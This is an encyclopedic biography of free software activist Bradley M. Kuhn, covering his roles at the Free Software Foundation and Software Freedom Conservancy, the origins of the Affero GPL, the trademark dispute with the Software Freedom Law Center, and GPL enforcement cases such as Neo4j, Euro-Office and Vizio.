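# Bradley M. Kuhn: a career in free software, from the Free Software Foundation to AI licensing

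## Career: the organisations Kuhn worked for and led

Bradley M. Kuhn is an American free software activist. He ran the Free Software Foundation (the Foundation) from 2001 to 2005 and proposed the idea behind the Affero GPL, a licence for software that people use over a network. He is now Policy Fellow at Software Freedom Conservancy (the Conservancy), a New York charity that gives free software projects a legal home. Recent pages, including his own website, spell his name Kühn.

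Most of Kuhn's work concerns copyleft, a way of licensing software so that everyone who receives it keeps the right to change and share it. Because of that work, people listen to him on AI. Companies trained AI code assistants on public code that included copyleft programs, and programmers want to know whether the licence conditions still apply after training. Companies also label AI models they publish "open source", and people disagree about what a developer must release to use that label. This disagreement led Kuhn to stand in 2025 for the board of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the definition of open source software. He ran on a joint platform with the lawyer Richard Fontana, and its first item was the repeal of OSI's definition of open source AI.

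### Free software, copyleft and the GPL

Free software is software that users may run, study, change and share. "Free" refers to these rights, and a company may charge money for free software. Users of proprietary software lack some or all of these rights. To study or change a program, a user needs its source code, the text that programmers write, because the computer usually runs a translation of that text into machine instructions that people can barely read. The abbreviation FOSS, for free and open source software, also covers programs whose authors prefer the term "open source".

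Copyright law forbids most copying and changing of a program unless the author agrees. If the author allows everything, a company can improve the program and sell its version as proprietary software. Copyleft prevents this because the author keeps the copyright and lets everyone change and share the work only on condition that those who receive it get the same rights. The best-known copyleft licence is the GNU General Public License (GPL). The Free Software Foundation, which Richard Stallman founded in 1985, published version 2 in 1991 and version 3 in 2007.

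Suppose a company alters BusyBox, a bundle of small system tools under version 2 of the GPL, to suit its internet routers and ships it in every router. The company needs no permission and pays nothing, but it must give its customers the source code of the altered version, or a written offer to supply it, and let them change that code and pass it on under the GPL. It must also supply the scripts that build the program from the source and install it. The source code and scripts together are the Corresponding Source. SoCal Linux Expo (2026), in its programme for a talk on the Conservancy's lawsuit against the television maker Vizio, listed the scripts among the things the Conservancy wants from Vizio. A company that alters BusyBox for its own offices and never ships it has none of these obligations.

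The law firm DLA Piper (2026) urges companies to understand such licences to avoid having to disclose the source code of their own proprietary software.

### From Perl to the Foundation

Kuhn says he began volunteering in 1992, when he started using an early Linux-based system and contributing to free software projects. During the 1990s he worked as a system administrator and software developer. He also taught computer science for a year at a Cincinnati high school, in a Linux lab the students had built. He chose a career in non-profits partly because of a bad early experience writing proprietary software.

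His technical work centred on the Perl programming language. For a master's degree at the University of Cincinnati, which he finished in 2001, he studied how to port Perl to the Java Virtual Machine, the program that lets Java software run on different kinds of computer. If Perl ran there too, programs in the two languages could use each other's parts. The Java Virtual Machine is stack-based, meaning that it keeps the values it is working on in a pile and takes them off the top, and Kuhn found that Perl fitted this design badly. His finding became part of the case for Parrot, a new virtual machine that Perl's developers set out to build. Larry Wall, who created Perl, sat on the thesis committee. In 2000 Kuhn also headed the licensing committee for Perl 6, a planned redesign of the language, and wrote its proposals on licensing.

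The Foundation hired Kuhn part-time in January 2000 as Stallman's assistant, made him full-time later that year and appointed him executive director in March 2001. He had already suggested and started the Foundation's list of licences, which identifies those that count as free and those that programmers can combine with the GPL. He argued against licence proliferation, the habit of writing a new licence where an existing one would do. As director he launched the associate membership programme, whose members pay regular dues to support the Foundation. He also turned its GPL enforcement into a standing operation, the GPL Compliance Lab, and devised the Affero clause.

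The largest outside threat of those years was a lawsuit that the software company SCO filed against IBM in 2003. SCO said it owned the Unix operating system and alleged that IBM had put Unix code into Linux. SCO later subpoenaed the Foundation. Kuhn led the Foundation's response and wrote publicly about the subpoena in May 2004.

### The Law Center and stet

Kuhn left in March 2005 for the new Software Freedom Law Center (the Law Center), a non-profit that gives free software projects legal help. Eben Moglen, a law professor at Columbia, founded it. According to the Foundation's notice in Linux Today, *FSF Announces New Executive Director*, Kuhn wanted a technical role again and would be Chief Technology Officer. An earlier biography from Software Freedom Conservancy instead lists him as FOSS Community Liaison and Technology Director, and one hosted by the Free Software Foundation lists him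 as Policy Analyst and Technology Director from 2005 to 2010.

The technical part of the job included managing the production of stet, a web system for public comments on the drafts of GPL version 3. Readers attached comments to specific passages, so the drafters could see which words people objected to. Kuhn also helped Moglen, Stallman and Fontana with the drafting.

### The Conservancy

The Law Center could give projects free legal advice, but they needed other help too, so it launched the Conservancy in 2006. Kuhn was president and did most of the work on nights, weekends and lunch breaks. In October 2010 the Conservancy announced him as its full-time executive director (Software Freedom Conservancy, 2010).

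Sources disagree about when Kuhn became the Software Freedom Conservancy's first employee. Brockmeier (2010), in *Bradley Kuhn dives in full-time at the Software Freedom Conservancy*, called him the first employee in October 2010 but added that he would work as a volunteer until 2011. Kuhn's own biographies give 2011. In *It May Be Boring, But Worth Reading Anyway*, which explains the charity's tax filing, Kuhn (2012) clarified that he was a full-time volunteer from 1 October 2010 and a paid employee from 1 January 2011.

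Most free software projects begin as a group of volunteers with no legal existence. Such a group has trouble signing a contract for a conference venue or owning a trademark, and its American donors get no tax deduction. It could found its own charity, but it would have to incorporate, apply for tax-exempt status and make annual filings. The Conservancy lets projects share its charitable status instead, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. It receives donations and earmarks them for the project, negotiates contracts, reimburses developers' travel, holds trademarks and domain names, and enforces licences if the project wants it to.

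Mercurial, a program that tracks changes to source code, is an example of how this worked. Its lead developer, Matt Mackall, wanted to work on it full-time. Supporters gave money to the Conservancy for Mercurial, and the Conservancy paid Mackall as a contractor. Mackall told Brockmeier that the organisation took "a load of paperwork off our plate". The Conservancy had 22 member projects in October 2010 and more than 40 by June 2022.

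A member project must use a licence that both the Foundation and OSI approve, and spend its money in line with the charitable mission. The developers make the technical choices. Mercurial was a member alongside two of its competitors, Git and Darcs. Kuhn wrote in 2011 that he reluctantly accepted even projects' decisions to host their code on GitHub, which was itself proprietary.

Kuhn argued for non-profit homes partly because volunteers who need not do the bookkeeping can write software. His case also concerned the power of companies, which by 2010 were paying many developers to write free software. He asked Brockmeier's readers whether for-profit companies should "have all the power" or whether a well-funded non-profit sector should exist beside them. He did not want the Conservancy to be the only such home, since a company that sued it over one project would affect all the others. Some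 projects preferred the less hands-on approach of Software in the Public Interest, an older organisation of the same kind. The Apache Software Foundation pooled donations and required projects to use its own licence.

The Conservancy found it harder to keep its own budget independent of companies. For 2011, it had enough cash to cover about six months of operating expenses. Kuhn did not want to rely on corporate donors, but he expected a contribution from Google. Brockmeier thought the organisation needed a more aggressive fundraising plan.

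Kuhn was director until 31 March 2014, when Karen Sandler, a lawyer who had run the GNOME Foundation, took over. In *The Change in My Role at Conservancy*, Kuhn (2014) wrote that he had been doing "basically two full-time jobs" because nearly everything needed his personal attention. According to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Karen Sandler joins Conservancy's Management Team* (2014), he stayed on as president and board member and took a new staff title, Distinguished Technologist. He became Policy Fellow no later than 2 July 2020, when Kuhn (2020) put a new biography on the Conservancy's website that gave his titles as Policy Fellow and Hacker-in-Residence.

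In 2012 he received an O'Reilly Open Source Award for his work on copyleft licensing.

### Off the Foundation's board

Kuhn remained involved with the Foundation as a director and as one of the Voting Members, who elect the directors. The Foundation announced him as a director in March 2010, although his OSI candidate page lists him on the board from 2004. Both roles ended in October 2019, four weeks after Stallman's resignation.

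Stallman resigned as president and board member of the Free Software Foundation on 16 September 2019, according to the foundation's *Richard M. Stallman resigns* (2019). He resigned over emails he had sent to a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) mailing list about Virginia Giuffre, a victim of Jeffrey Epstein's sex trafficking, and the late MIT professor Marvin Minsky, whom she had accused of sexual assault. Stallman wrote that she had presented herself to Minsky as willing, and called the accusation an injustice. On the day he resigned, the Conservancy condemned the emails in *Richard Stallman Does Not and Cannot Speak for the Free Software Movement* (2019). Kuhn, who had duties to both organisations, took no part in that statement.

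He gave his own view a month later in *On the Controversial Events Regarding the Free Software Foundation* (2019). He wrote that he had pressed inside the Foundation for two years for limits on Stallman's public statements about sexual morality. He argued that a leader who campaigns on a second controversial subject drowns out the organisation's cause, and he did not treat this as a question of free speech. He described his own exit only as the end of his affiliation, and some commentators reported that he had resigned.

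In 2023 he corrected them, writing that the Voting Members had removed him from all his roles by a single vote, mainly because he wanted stricter conditions for Stallman's return to the board, including a complete apology. He had also demanded more openness about the Foundation's governance. Stallman had given up his board seat but kept his voting membership, and according to Kuhn, Stallman voted with the majority.

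The Foundation does not appear to have published its own account of the vote. During the crisis it had asked directors and members to leave all comment to its officers. Stallman's position is reported mostly by Kuhn. Stallman complained of "prudish intimidation", and in April 2021 he repeated that the accusation against Minsky was unjust. Kuhn admits that he is telling one side. As a member he was well placed to know the count, but his claim that the majority acted early to keep him from blocking Stallman's return is his interpretation of their motives, and he says there were other reasons too.

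Stallman rejoined the board in March 2021. The Foundation presented Kuhn with its 2020 Award for the Advancement of Free Software on 20 March 2021.

### The dispute over the Conservancy's name

The break with the Law Center has lasted longer. The parting looked friendly in 2010, when Moglen said in the Software Freedom Conservancy's announcement that the Law Center could "think of no one better than Bradley" for the job. Years later, Moglen said in a sworn declaration that he had terminated Kuhn's employment, and that Kuhn had then organised a "coup" to remove him from the Conservancy's board.

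On 22 September 2017 the Law Center petitioned the US Patent and Trademark Office to cancel the trademark "Software Freedom Conservancy". Software Freedom Conservancy (2017) called the move "bizarre and frivolous". It pointed out that the Law Center had launched the organisation and had not objected to the name in eleven years. Moglen and Choudhary (2017) replied in *Concerning a Statement by the Conservancy* that people were actually confusing the two organisations and that the Law Center's mark was older. They described a petition to cancel as the ordinary remedy, with no claim for damages. They also said that they had asked for a meeting for almost three years and that Kuhn and Sandler had never agreed to one.

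Whether the Law Center had raised the name before 2017 mattered legally, because a trademark owner who stays silent for years can lose the right to object. Kuhn (2017) described the Law Center's earlier complaints in *Context on Conservancy's Filing for Summary Judgment with the TTAB*, and none of those he described concerned the name. In 2013 Moglen had warned him that the Conservancy might lose its charitable status by relying on a few large grants. Kuhn spent months checking and concluded, with a lawyer's help, that the status was safe. From 2014 to 2016 the Law Center accused the Conservancy and the Foundation of plagiarising its publications in their joint guide to copyleft. Kuhn denied this too. The two accounts can still both be true, because Kuhn himself says that the Law Center kept demanding meetings, and a complaint saved for a meeting that never took place would not appear in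 the emails he relied on.

In December 2017, in *Conservancy: How and Why We Should Settle*, Moglen (2017) offered the Conservancy a permanent free licence to use the name, in exchange for a mutual release of claims and a binding promise not to disparage each other. He also alleged fraud in its trademark application. An applicant must swear that, to its knowledge, nobody else has the right to a confusingly similar trademark, and Moglen argued that Kuhn and Sandler, both former Law Center employees, knew this was untrue. The Conservancy refused the offer the same day in *SFLC: Escalation Disguised as "Settlement Offer"* (2017). It said it did not need a licence, and its lawyer called the fraud claim "unequivocally unfounded".

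The case then stalled. A dispute over who could question the witnesses accounted for more than two years of the delay. Moglen planned to depose Kuhn and Sandler himself, but the Conservancy asked the trademark office's appeal board to exclude him, submitting declarations that he had screamed at Kuhn and repeatedly threatened Sandler. In October 2023 Software Freedom Conservancy (2023) and its European ally, Free Software Foundation Europe, announced that neither would work with Moglen, citing years of reported abusive behaviour. In *Noises Off*, Moglen (2023) declined to argue a pending case in public and said that the European group had never investigated a conduct complaint he had filed with it in 2020.

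The board ruled on the depositions that November. Moglen had argued that the witnesses' fear of him was no reason to deny the Law Center the lawyer of its choice. In *Software Freedom Law Center v. Software Freedom Conservancy*, Judge Elgin (2023) found that Moglen's presence would probably harm both witnesses and that the Law Center's outside lawyers could ask the questions. She barred him from attending in person or by video. She did not decide who was right about the trademark or about how Kuhn's job at the Law Center had ended.

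The board has still not decided whether to cancel the mark. Since October 2025, the Law Center has asked three times, with the Conservancy's consent, to suspend the case for settlement talks, according to Gleanmark's docket tracker, *Software Freedom Law Center — TTAB Proceedings*. The latest suspension dates from 8 May 2026.

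## The Affero GPL: source code for people who use software over a network

The GPL's obligations begin when someone distributes a program. This covered most situations when version 2 came out, because people generally got a copy of any program they used. By 2001, more and more people were using a web browser to access programs that ran on a company's server. The company never gave them a copy, so it didn't have to give them the source code, however much it had changed the program. Activists called this the application service provider problem, after the name then in use for such companies. The GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains that if someone improves a program and runs the improved version on a server without ever releasing it, the program's original developer never gets to use the improvements.

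Suppose a developer releases a photo-sharing program, and a hosting company adds a search feature and opens its version to the public. What the site's users can demand depends on the licence:

- **GPL version 2:** They can demand nothing, because the company has distributed nothing.
- **AGPL version 1:** If the developer's program already let users request its complete source code, the company must keep that feature, and users can request the source of the company's version, search feature included. If the developer's program had no such feature, they can demand nothing.
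- **AGPL version 3:** The company must prominently offer all of them the Corresponding Source of its version, free of charge, whether or not the original program did so.

A company that runs the program unchanged takes on no new duty under any of the three.

### A program that prints its own source

Kuhn traces the Affero clause to a meeting at MIT on 8 January 2002, where he, Stallman and Moglen spent a day discussing changes to the GPL. In *stet and AGPLv3*, Kuhn (2007) recalls talking to Moglen by telephone a few days later and pointing out section 2(c) of GPL version 2, which people tended to forget. The section covers programs that take commands from a user interactively. If such a program normally displays a copyright and warranty notice when it starts, a modified version must display one too. The GPL therefore already prohibited one small modification, deleting the notice, to protect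 users.

Kuhn combined this with the quine, an old computer science exercise in which a program prints its own source code. A web program can do much the same by giving its users a link to download its source. He proposed a new section 2(d) to prohibit anyone from removing this feature from a program that has it, and to require that the source it supplies always be complete.

Kuhn's clause is a roundabout way to regulate servers. A simpler clause would have required anyone who runs the program as a network service to offer the source. *Reading AGPL*, a lawyer's guide to the licence, suggests that the Foundation avoided this because it counts running a program for any purpose among the basic freedoms, and because copyright law clearly gives authors control over changes to their work. Kuhn's clause places the duty on people who change the program, so running it stays unrestricted.

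Affero Inc. had a practical need for the clause. The company ran a web service through which members of online communities could reward each other's contributions and donate to non-profits, and its president, Henri Poole, had urged the Foundation to solve the server problem. Affero's software already let users download its source from any screen. In March 2002, with the Foundation's permission, the company published AGPL version 1, which was GPL version 2 with section 2(d) added. The Foundation said in *FSF Announces Support of the Affero GPL, First Copyleft License for Web* (2002) that it was considering the same clause for GPL version 3. Affero prepared for this in section 9 of its licence, which let people move a program to GPL version 3 if that version contained equivalent terms (SPDX, *Affero General Public License v1.0*).

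### Why it stayed a separate licence

GPL version 3 came out without the clause, and the Foundation released AGPL version 3 as a separate licence on 19 November 2007. Its text is nearly identical to GPL version 3 apart from a paragraph in section 13 with the network requirement. Kuhn wrote that week that the public consultation had shown a preference for a separate licence. As *Reading AGPL* explains, a single licence would have extended the network requirement to all the Foundation's existing GPL software as it moved to version 3. Having two licences let each developer decide whether to adopt the requirement. The Foundation also wrote both so that programmers could combine code under one with code under the other.

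Kuhn was "elated" in 2007 that the clause had survived at all. He sounded less happy in the abstract for his talk *The Affero GPLv3* (Southern California Linux Expo, 2013), which described the Foundation as having "relegated" the clause to its own licence in the hope that developers would adopt it, which they were slow to do.

Section 13 applies to everyone "interacting with it remotely through a computer network". Many commenters on the draft worried that this would cover mail servers and web servers as well as websites. brett (2007) replied in *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3* that the Foundation intended it to. Some game developers wanted a licence that kept both the server and the players' software free, and a narrower phrase might have missed future kinds of network use. Developers who disliked the requirement could use the ordinary GPL.

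A well-known case involving the clause began in October 2021, when Trump Media and Technology Group put a test version of its social network, Truth Social, online. The site appeared to run on Mastodon, a social networking program under AGPL version 3. Many people opened accounts before the company took the site down. Kuhn (2021) argued in *Trump's Social Media Platform and the Affero General Public License (of Mastodon)* that the company owed the source code to everyone who had used the site, however briefly. If it did not supply the code within 30 days, he wrote, it would permanently lose its rights in the software. The Conservancy now also accuses the 3D printer maker Bambu Lab of violating the licence.

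### Who thought of it

In January 2016, Kuhn added a footnote to his 2007 post, saying he had found emails from early 2002 in which Poole quoted a proposal by Moglen. According to Kuhn, Moglen had presented the idea as his own, an estimated 36 to 48 hours or less after hearing it from Kuhn. Kuhn thought Moglen had misremembered, and did not accuse him of plagiarism. The lapse surprised Kuhn, because he had needed to explain to Moglen what a quine was. He also recalled Moglen telling him in 2007, "you certainly should take credit for the Affero GPL".

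Kuhn claims credit for the idea but not for the whole text. He says that Moglen, Poole, Stallman and a lawyer Poole hired contributed to version 1, and that Fontana, David Turner and Brett Smith had input into section 13.

Moglen does not seem to have published an account of the phone call. In August 2004 he told OSI's licence discussion list that he was responsible for a drafting error in section 2(d), which fits Kuhn's description of him as one of the people who wrote the text. Neither that statement nor the Foundation's 2002 announcement establishes who had the idea. The announcement quoted Moglen and Poole but did not mention Kuhn, who was then the Foundation's executive director. The detail in Kuhn's account makes it believable, but almost all the evidence comes from him, and his footnote describes the emails without reproducing them.

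The date is uncertain too. In a 2007 post, Kuhn wrote that the phone call took place in January 2002. In his 2021 article, he describes working the idea out in late 2001 but, a few paragraphs later, says he invented it in 2002. The date is also given as late February 2002, which would have left only a few weeks to write and publish the licence. January fits best with his statement that version 1 appeared within two months, and he may have been rereading section 2(c) before then.

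### Objections to the licence

Complaints reached OSI's mailing list within days of the 2002 announcement. Under section 2(d), programmers "must not remove that facility" for requesting source, and must also offer an equivalent one. Cavalier (2002), in *Affero GPL. Badgeware?*, asked what would happen if a programmer replaced the feature with a better one. Poole answered that an equivalent was enough. Cavalier replied that courts try to give every clause a meaning, so a judge might read the ban on removal as a separate requirement. He had a point, and section 13 of version 3 has no such ban.

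Version 1 also required the server to send the source by HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, which made little sense for a program that used a different one. This was the error Moglen admitted in 2004. He proposed that the program should send its source by whatever protocol it used for everything else. Rousskov (2004), in *Affero GPL 2(d)*, objected that some protocols cannot carry a source download and that some small devices have no memory to spare for the feature. Version 3 avoids most of these problems by letting the company put the source on any network server, so a program can tell its users where to find it. The program still has to make the offer prominently, which is awkward for software without its own screen.

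Version 3 still has other gaps. The duty to offer source falls on whoever modifies the program, who may not be the one running it. If a contractor modifies a blogging program and gives it to a client, the client can argue that it changed nothing and owes its readers no source. The preamble refers to server operators, but *Reading AGPL* doubts that a court would let the preamble override a clear clause.

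The same guide describes section 13 as the part that scares lawyers at internet companies, because they struggle to tell where the Corresponding Source ends. A large website may consist of dozens of programs that call one another over a network, and the licence is unclear about whether using an AGPL program among them obliges the company to release the source code of the others. A cautious lawyer will tell the company to avoid AGPL software altogether.

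Some software companies profit from that caution. A company that owns all the copyright in a program can publish it under the AGPL and then sell a proprietary licence to customers who are afraid of the AGPL's terms. Kuhn calls this proprietary relicensing. By 2013 he thought it had become the most common use of AGPL version 3, and he called it "a corrupted use of the license". He preferred projects such as GNU MediaGoblin, which used the licence to put users and developers on an equal footing.

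ONLYOFFICE, an office suite owned by the Latvian company Ascensio System, offers both kinds of licence. In *Your guide to the ONLYOFFICE license and Trademark Policy*, Ksenija (2026) presents the paid versions as a service to large organisations that want support, legal assurances and extra features. This defence is partly fair, since people who take the free version still get their AGPL rights. But a company that makes its money by selling exceptions has a reason to make the free version less attractive, and some companies have done so by adding restrictions to its licence.

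### Removing added restrictions

Kuhn often saw this under GPL version 2. A company would include the full GPL with its program but state in a separate file that nobody could modify or redistribute the program commercially. Version 2 barred people from adding restrictions when they passed a program on, but it did not stop the original copyright holder from contradicting its own licence. Users had to assume that the stricter terms applied.

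Section 7 of version 3 of the GPL and AGPL was the remedy. It lists six kinds of condition that a copyright holder may add, such as a requirement to preserve "reasonable legal notices or author attributions". Any other added condition that limits users' rights is a "further restriction", and anyone who receives the program "may remove that term". In *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware* (2026), Kuhn warned that using this right takes courage, because the companies that add such terms are often the ones most willing to sue.

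Neo4j, a database company, released its Enterprise Edition under the full AGPL plus the Commons Clause, a restriction on commercial use. John Mark Suhy, whose partnership with Neo4j the company had cancelled, removed the clause and redistributed the software under the AGPL alone. Neo4j sued him and his company PureThink in California, mostly over trademarks, and the trial court held that he had no right to remove the clause. The Open Source Initiative's *User beware* quotes the court's reasoning that the AGPL defines "you" as the person receiving the licence, so sections 7 and 10 stop recipients, but not the copyright holder, from adding restrictions.

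Kuhn (2022), in *An Erroneous Preliminary Injunction Granted in Neo4j v. PureThink*, replied that this makes the removal right almost useless, since section 10 already deals with restrictions that people add when they pass the software on. Fontana, the Foundation's lawyer during the drafting, agreed that the right was aimed at copyright holders like Neo4j. Kuhn accepted that the drafters' intentions cannot override the text, and that Neo4j could have written its own licence under another name.

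Kuhn has the better argument about the wording. The sentence about removal gives a right to "you", the recipient, so the court's definition of "you" supports Suhy. Neo4j's best reply is that a copyright holder can offer software on any terms, and that everyone could see Neo4j did not mean to offer the AGPL without the Commons Clause.

No appeals court has decided between them. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit only left a preliminary injunction in place while the case continued. Kuhn served as an expert witness for the defence, but his report did not persuade the trial court. When Suhy later appealed, the Foundation filed a brief about the AGPL (Free Software Foundation, 2025). The Software Freedom Conservancy says it filed one too, but heise online's *Possible precedent* reported that its attempt was unsuccessful. The case then ended in a voluntary dismissal. The trial court's reading therefore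 binds no other court, but anyone else who removes such a clause has no favourable ruling to rely on.

### ONLYOFFICE and Nextcloud

The same right came up again in March 2026, when the cloud software company Nextcloud and the hosting company IONOS launched Euro-Office, an office suite built from ONLYOFFICE's code. ONLYOFFICE had added two terms to the AGPL. One required anyone distributing the program to keep its original logo, and the other refused permission to use its trademarks. Euro-Office dropped the logo requirement. On 30 March, Sergey (2026), in *ONLYOFFICE flags license violations in “Euro-Office” project by Nextcloud and IONOS*, accused the project of breaking the licence and international intellectual property law.

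Kuhn took Nextcloud's side in April. He argued that a logo is neither a legal notice nor an author attribution, so section 7 did not allow ONLYOFFICE to require it. The two terms also contradicted each other, because users had to keep a logo they had no permission to display. He had made a similar argument about another program in Kuhn (2022), *Does the LinShare "attribution" notice violate OSD?*, and he offered to be an expert witness if Nextcloud ended up in court. Nextcloud's *Euro-Office* relied on him and on the Foundation. ONLYOFFICE's chief executive had invited Euro-Office's developers to ask the Foundation for a review, and the Foundation then publicly agreed with the developers, according to Slashdot's *FSF to OnlyOffice*.

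ONLYOFFICE reasonably replied in its *Open Letter to the Euro-Office Team* that the AGPL never defines "author attributions", and that the Foundation published its narrow definition in January 2026, long after ONLYOFFICE chose its terms. The Neo4j case raised a different question, since hardly anyone would say that the Commons Clause fits section 7's list, whereas ONLYOFFICE claimed that its logo requirement did. Even if the Foundation's definition is too narrow, ONLYOFFICE still had to explain how anyone could keep the logo without permission to use it.

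ONLYOFFICE has since moved most of the way towards Kuhn's position. Its letter asked for a credit in an "About" section, and its May guide to the licence asks for notices naming ONLYOFFICE as the original developer but doesn't require keeping the logo. *Open source Euro-Office productivity suite to launch June 9* (2026) reported that Nextcloud's chief executive, Frank Karlitschek, declared the conflict "now resolved" in May, but that ONLYOFFICE's commercial director denied there was any agreement. In August Nextcloud said it would update its code to match ONLYOFFICE's new licence terms. Euro-Office meanwhile had its first production release in June and added a desktop app in November, as *Offline editing in the Nextcloud Office desktop app and the licensing dispute* (2026) reported.

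## Copyleft enforcement and the Copyleft Guide

Suhy and the Euro-Office developers could remove the terms they objected to because they already had the source code. The owner of a router or a television usually has only the machine instructions inside it. If the manufacturer withholds the source code, the owner can do little with the rights the GPL grants until someone makes the manufacturer release it. Kuhn has done this enforcement work since his time at the Foundation.

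Kuhn argues that a copyleft licence protects nobody if nobody enforces it, because companies soon learn that they can ignore its conditions. He wants violators to comply. A settlement may cover the cost of enforcement, but he believes no company should be able to pay for permission to keep violating the licence. He treats lawsuits as a last resort but is willing to use the courts. In *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* (2026), he called the courts the best place for "small, scrappy non-profit charities" to seek justice.

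### How a case runs

A case usually starts with an email from a user. The Conservancy's staff buy the product, look for copyleft programs in it, and check whether it came with source code or a written offer to supply it. If it came with neither, they write to the company. The company may then send files that it describes as complete. The staff try to compile the files into a program the device can run, and report what is missing. The company sends another version, and the staff test that one too.

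Enforcement can take years. Denver Gingerich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, described its dealings with the television maker Vizio in a talk, *The story of the Vizio lawsuit*. Users first reported Vizio in 2012. The Conservancy bought one of its televisions in 2018 and wrote to the company that August, expecting the source code within 30 days. The first version took five months. By the end of 2019 Vizio had sent six versions, and the Conservancy had answered each with a detailed report. None would fully compile, according to the legal complaint as summarised in PPC Land's *The Vizio open source trial that could shake the smart TV*. In January 2020 Vizio wrote that it hoped its chip supplier would soon have more. The Conservancy followed up six times over the next five months and received no reply.

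In *Dealing with Incomplete Copyleft Source That Doesn't Correspond*, Kuhn (2026) describes incomplete source as the most common violation today and the hardest to resolve. Some vendors hand over the public version of a program without their own changes. Others leave out the build scripts, or write different ones that don't work. The missing parts tend to be the hardest for an outsider to rewrite. On average, the Conservancy sends about fifteen rounds of reports before it gets valid source.

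Kuhn thinks violations used to be misunderstandings but that nearly all are now deliberate. In an undated post, the Software Freedom Conservancy was less sure, suggesting that the list of fixes might overwhelm companies, or that they might take an individual's silence for satisfaction when the person had run out of patience. Fifteen rounds are hard to explain as a misunderstanding, but they don't prove bad intent, since a television maker may never have received the full source from the company that made its chips.

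Gingerich compared Vizio with Samsung to show what he expects of the scripts for building and installing the software. Samsung's instructions give the commands for compiling Linux and BusyBox. The owner copies the results to a USB stick, connects a computer to the television with a serial cable, and chooses from a menu which part of the software to replace. Under Vizio's instructions, the owner runs five scripts, which take several hours and leave more than a million files, with no explanation of what the files are or how to install them. Vizio had also supplied no source code for eight Linux modules on the television, most of which carry a GPL label.

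Kuhn lists three rights that users have while they wait. They may pass on whatever source they received and run the program on their own machines. Because the licence also covers the compiled program, they may also take it apart to work out what the vendor withheld, though Kuhn warns that vendors sometimes threaten people who do this.

### From private letters to lawsuits

Kuhn's GPL Compliance Lab at the Foundation worked mostly through private negotiation. A company could fix its violation without bad publicity, and the Foundation did not sue anyone during his years in charge.

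The Lab's best-known case began in 2003, when programmers noticed that the Linksys WRT54G wireless router ran Linux. Linksys, which Cisco had just bought, had not released the source code. Kuhn led a six-month enforcement action, and Linksys released source code in early 2004. The release was incomplete, but it gave volunteers enough to work out the rest and start OpenWrt, an operating system that people can install on many routers in place of the manufacturer's. The chip maker Broadcom refused to release the source for one module, so the volunteers distributed that module without it. As far as Kuhn knows, Broadcom never took action against them.

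Problems with Cisco's products continued after Kuhn left for the Law Center. The Foundation, represented by the Law Center, sued Cisco in December 2008 and settled in May 2009. Cisco agreed to appoint someone to oversee its compliance and donated to the Foundation.

By then the Law Center had already brought several suits for the BusyBox developers Erik Andersen and Rob Landley. The first, in 2007, was against Monsoon Multimedia, which made devices for watching home television over the internet. According to FOSS Force, it ended after about a month, when Monsoon agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell its customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against Xterasys and Verizon ended in similar settlements.

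In December 2009 the Conservancy, with Kuhn as its president, joined Andersen in suing Best Buy, Samsung and twelve other companies. Most settled, but Westinghouse Digital Electronics stopped defending itself. In 2010 the court ordered the company to pay $90,000 in damages and surrender its infringing televisions.

The termination clause in version 2 of the GPL gave the BusyBox plaintiffs strong leverage. A company that violates the license immediately loses the right to distribute the program, and starting to comply may not be enough to restore that right. The company needs the copyright holders' forgiveness. The plaintiffs could therefore forgive a company on the condition that it also comply for Linux and every other GPL program in the product. Version 3 is more lenient, and a first-time violator keeps its rights if it fixes the problem within 30 days of a notice.

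The Conservancy and the Foundation published their rules for using this leverage in October 2015, as the *Principles of Community-Oriented GPL Enforcement*. The rules reflected the practice Kuhn had built up at both organisations. Under these rules, enforcers should verify a violation carefully before acting, put compliance ahead of money, and go to court only when other methods have failed. They should also offer version 3's second chance to people who violate version 2. The rule about money was soon relevant to the case of Patrick McHardy, a Linux developer who was pursuing companies in Germany for payments. In 2016 his colleagues on Linux's networking code suspended him from their team.

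The Conservancy was already paying for a lawsuit when the Principles appeared. Christoph Hellwig, another Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in March 2015 after the Conservancy's negotiations with the company failed. VMware sold a proprietary system for running many virtual computers on one machine, and Hellwig said it contained Linux code he had written. If the Linux code and VMware's own code formed a single work, VMware owed its customers the source of both. The court dismissed the case in 2016 without deciding whether they did, because Hellwig had not shown precisely which protected code of his VMware was using. An appeals court agreed in 2019. Hellwig did not appeal further, and VMware said it would remove the disputed Linux code even though it had won.

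### Do lawsuits drive companies away?

A few weeks after Hellwig lost in 2016, Linux developers argued about enforcement on the mailing list for their annual summit. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains its stable releases, opposed lawsuits, though they accepted the GPL and wanted companies to comply with it. They argued that Linux had grown because companies came to trust its developers and found it cheaper to share their work. In their view, an engineer inside a violating company might, with patience, persuade it to comply and become a contributor, but if the company was sued, its lawyers would take over and advise it to use something else next time. The developers also asked why an outside charity should sue over Linux when so many of the people who wrote it did not want that.

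By then Landley had come to regret the BusyBox suits. He said that about a dozen lawsuits had not produced a single line of code worth adding to BusyBox. Some companies had instead started looking for a replacement. Landley supplied one himself in 2011, when he relaunched Toybox under a permissive licence, which lets companies keep their changes secret. Google later built Toybox into Android.

Kuhn and the Conservancy replied that they rarely sued. Hellwig's case was the only lawsuit over Linux that the Conservancy had funded, and it followed years of talks. Friendly persuasion works on companies that intend to comply, but others can keep corresponding indefinitely without complying. The Conservancy also judged success differently. It wanted device owners to be able to change the software on their devices, whether or not the developers gained anything. By that measure, it could cite OpenWrt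 as a success, as well as SamyGO, a project for modifying Samsung televisions that grew out of source code released after the 2009 suit.

Landley's evidence is good for BusyBox, a small program that one determined developer could replace, but weaker for Linux. Manufacturers kept building Linux into televisions, routers and phones after the lawsuits because replacing it would cost far more than complying with its license. Nobody has a reliable count of the companies that avoided copyleft software out of fear, so the full harm from the suits remains unknown. Patient negotiation can fail too, as it did with Vizio, which stopped answering after six rounds of free advice.

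The two camps did agree on some points. In 2017 many Linux developers, including Kroah-Hartman, publicly promised violators the same second chance that the Principles had recommended.

### Vizio: a buyer sues

In July 2021 the Conservancy's employees bought three more Vizio televisions and found no source code with any of them. The Conservancy sued Vizio that October in Orange County, California. It sued as a customer, whereas the plaintiffs in the BusyBox and VMware cases had relied on copyrights in the code.

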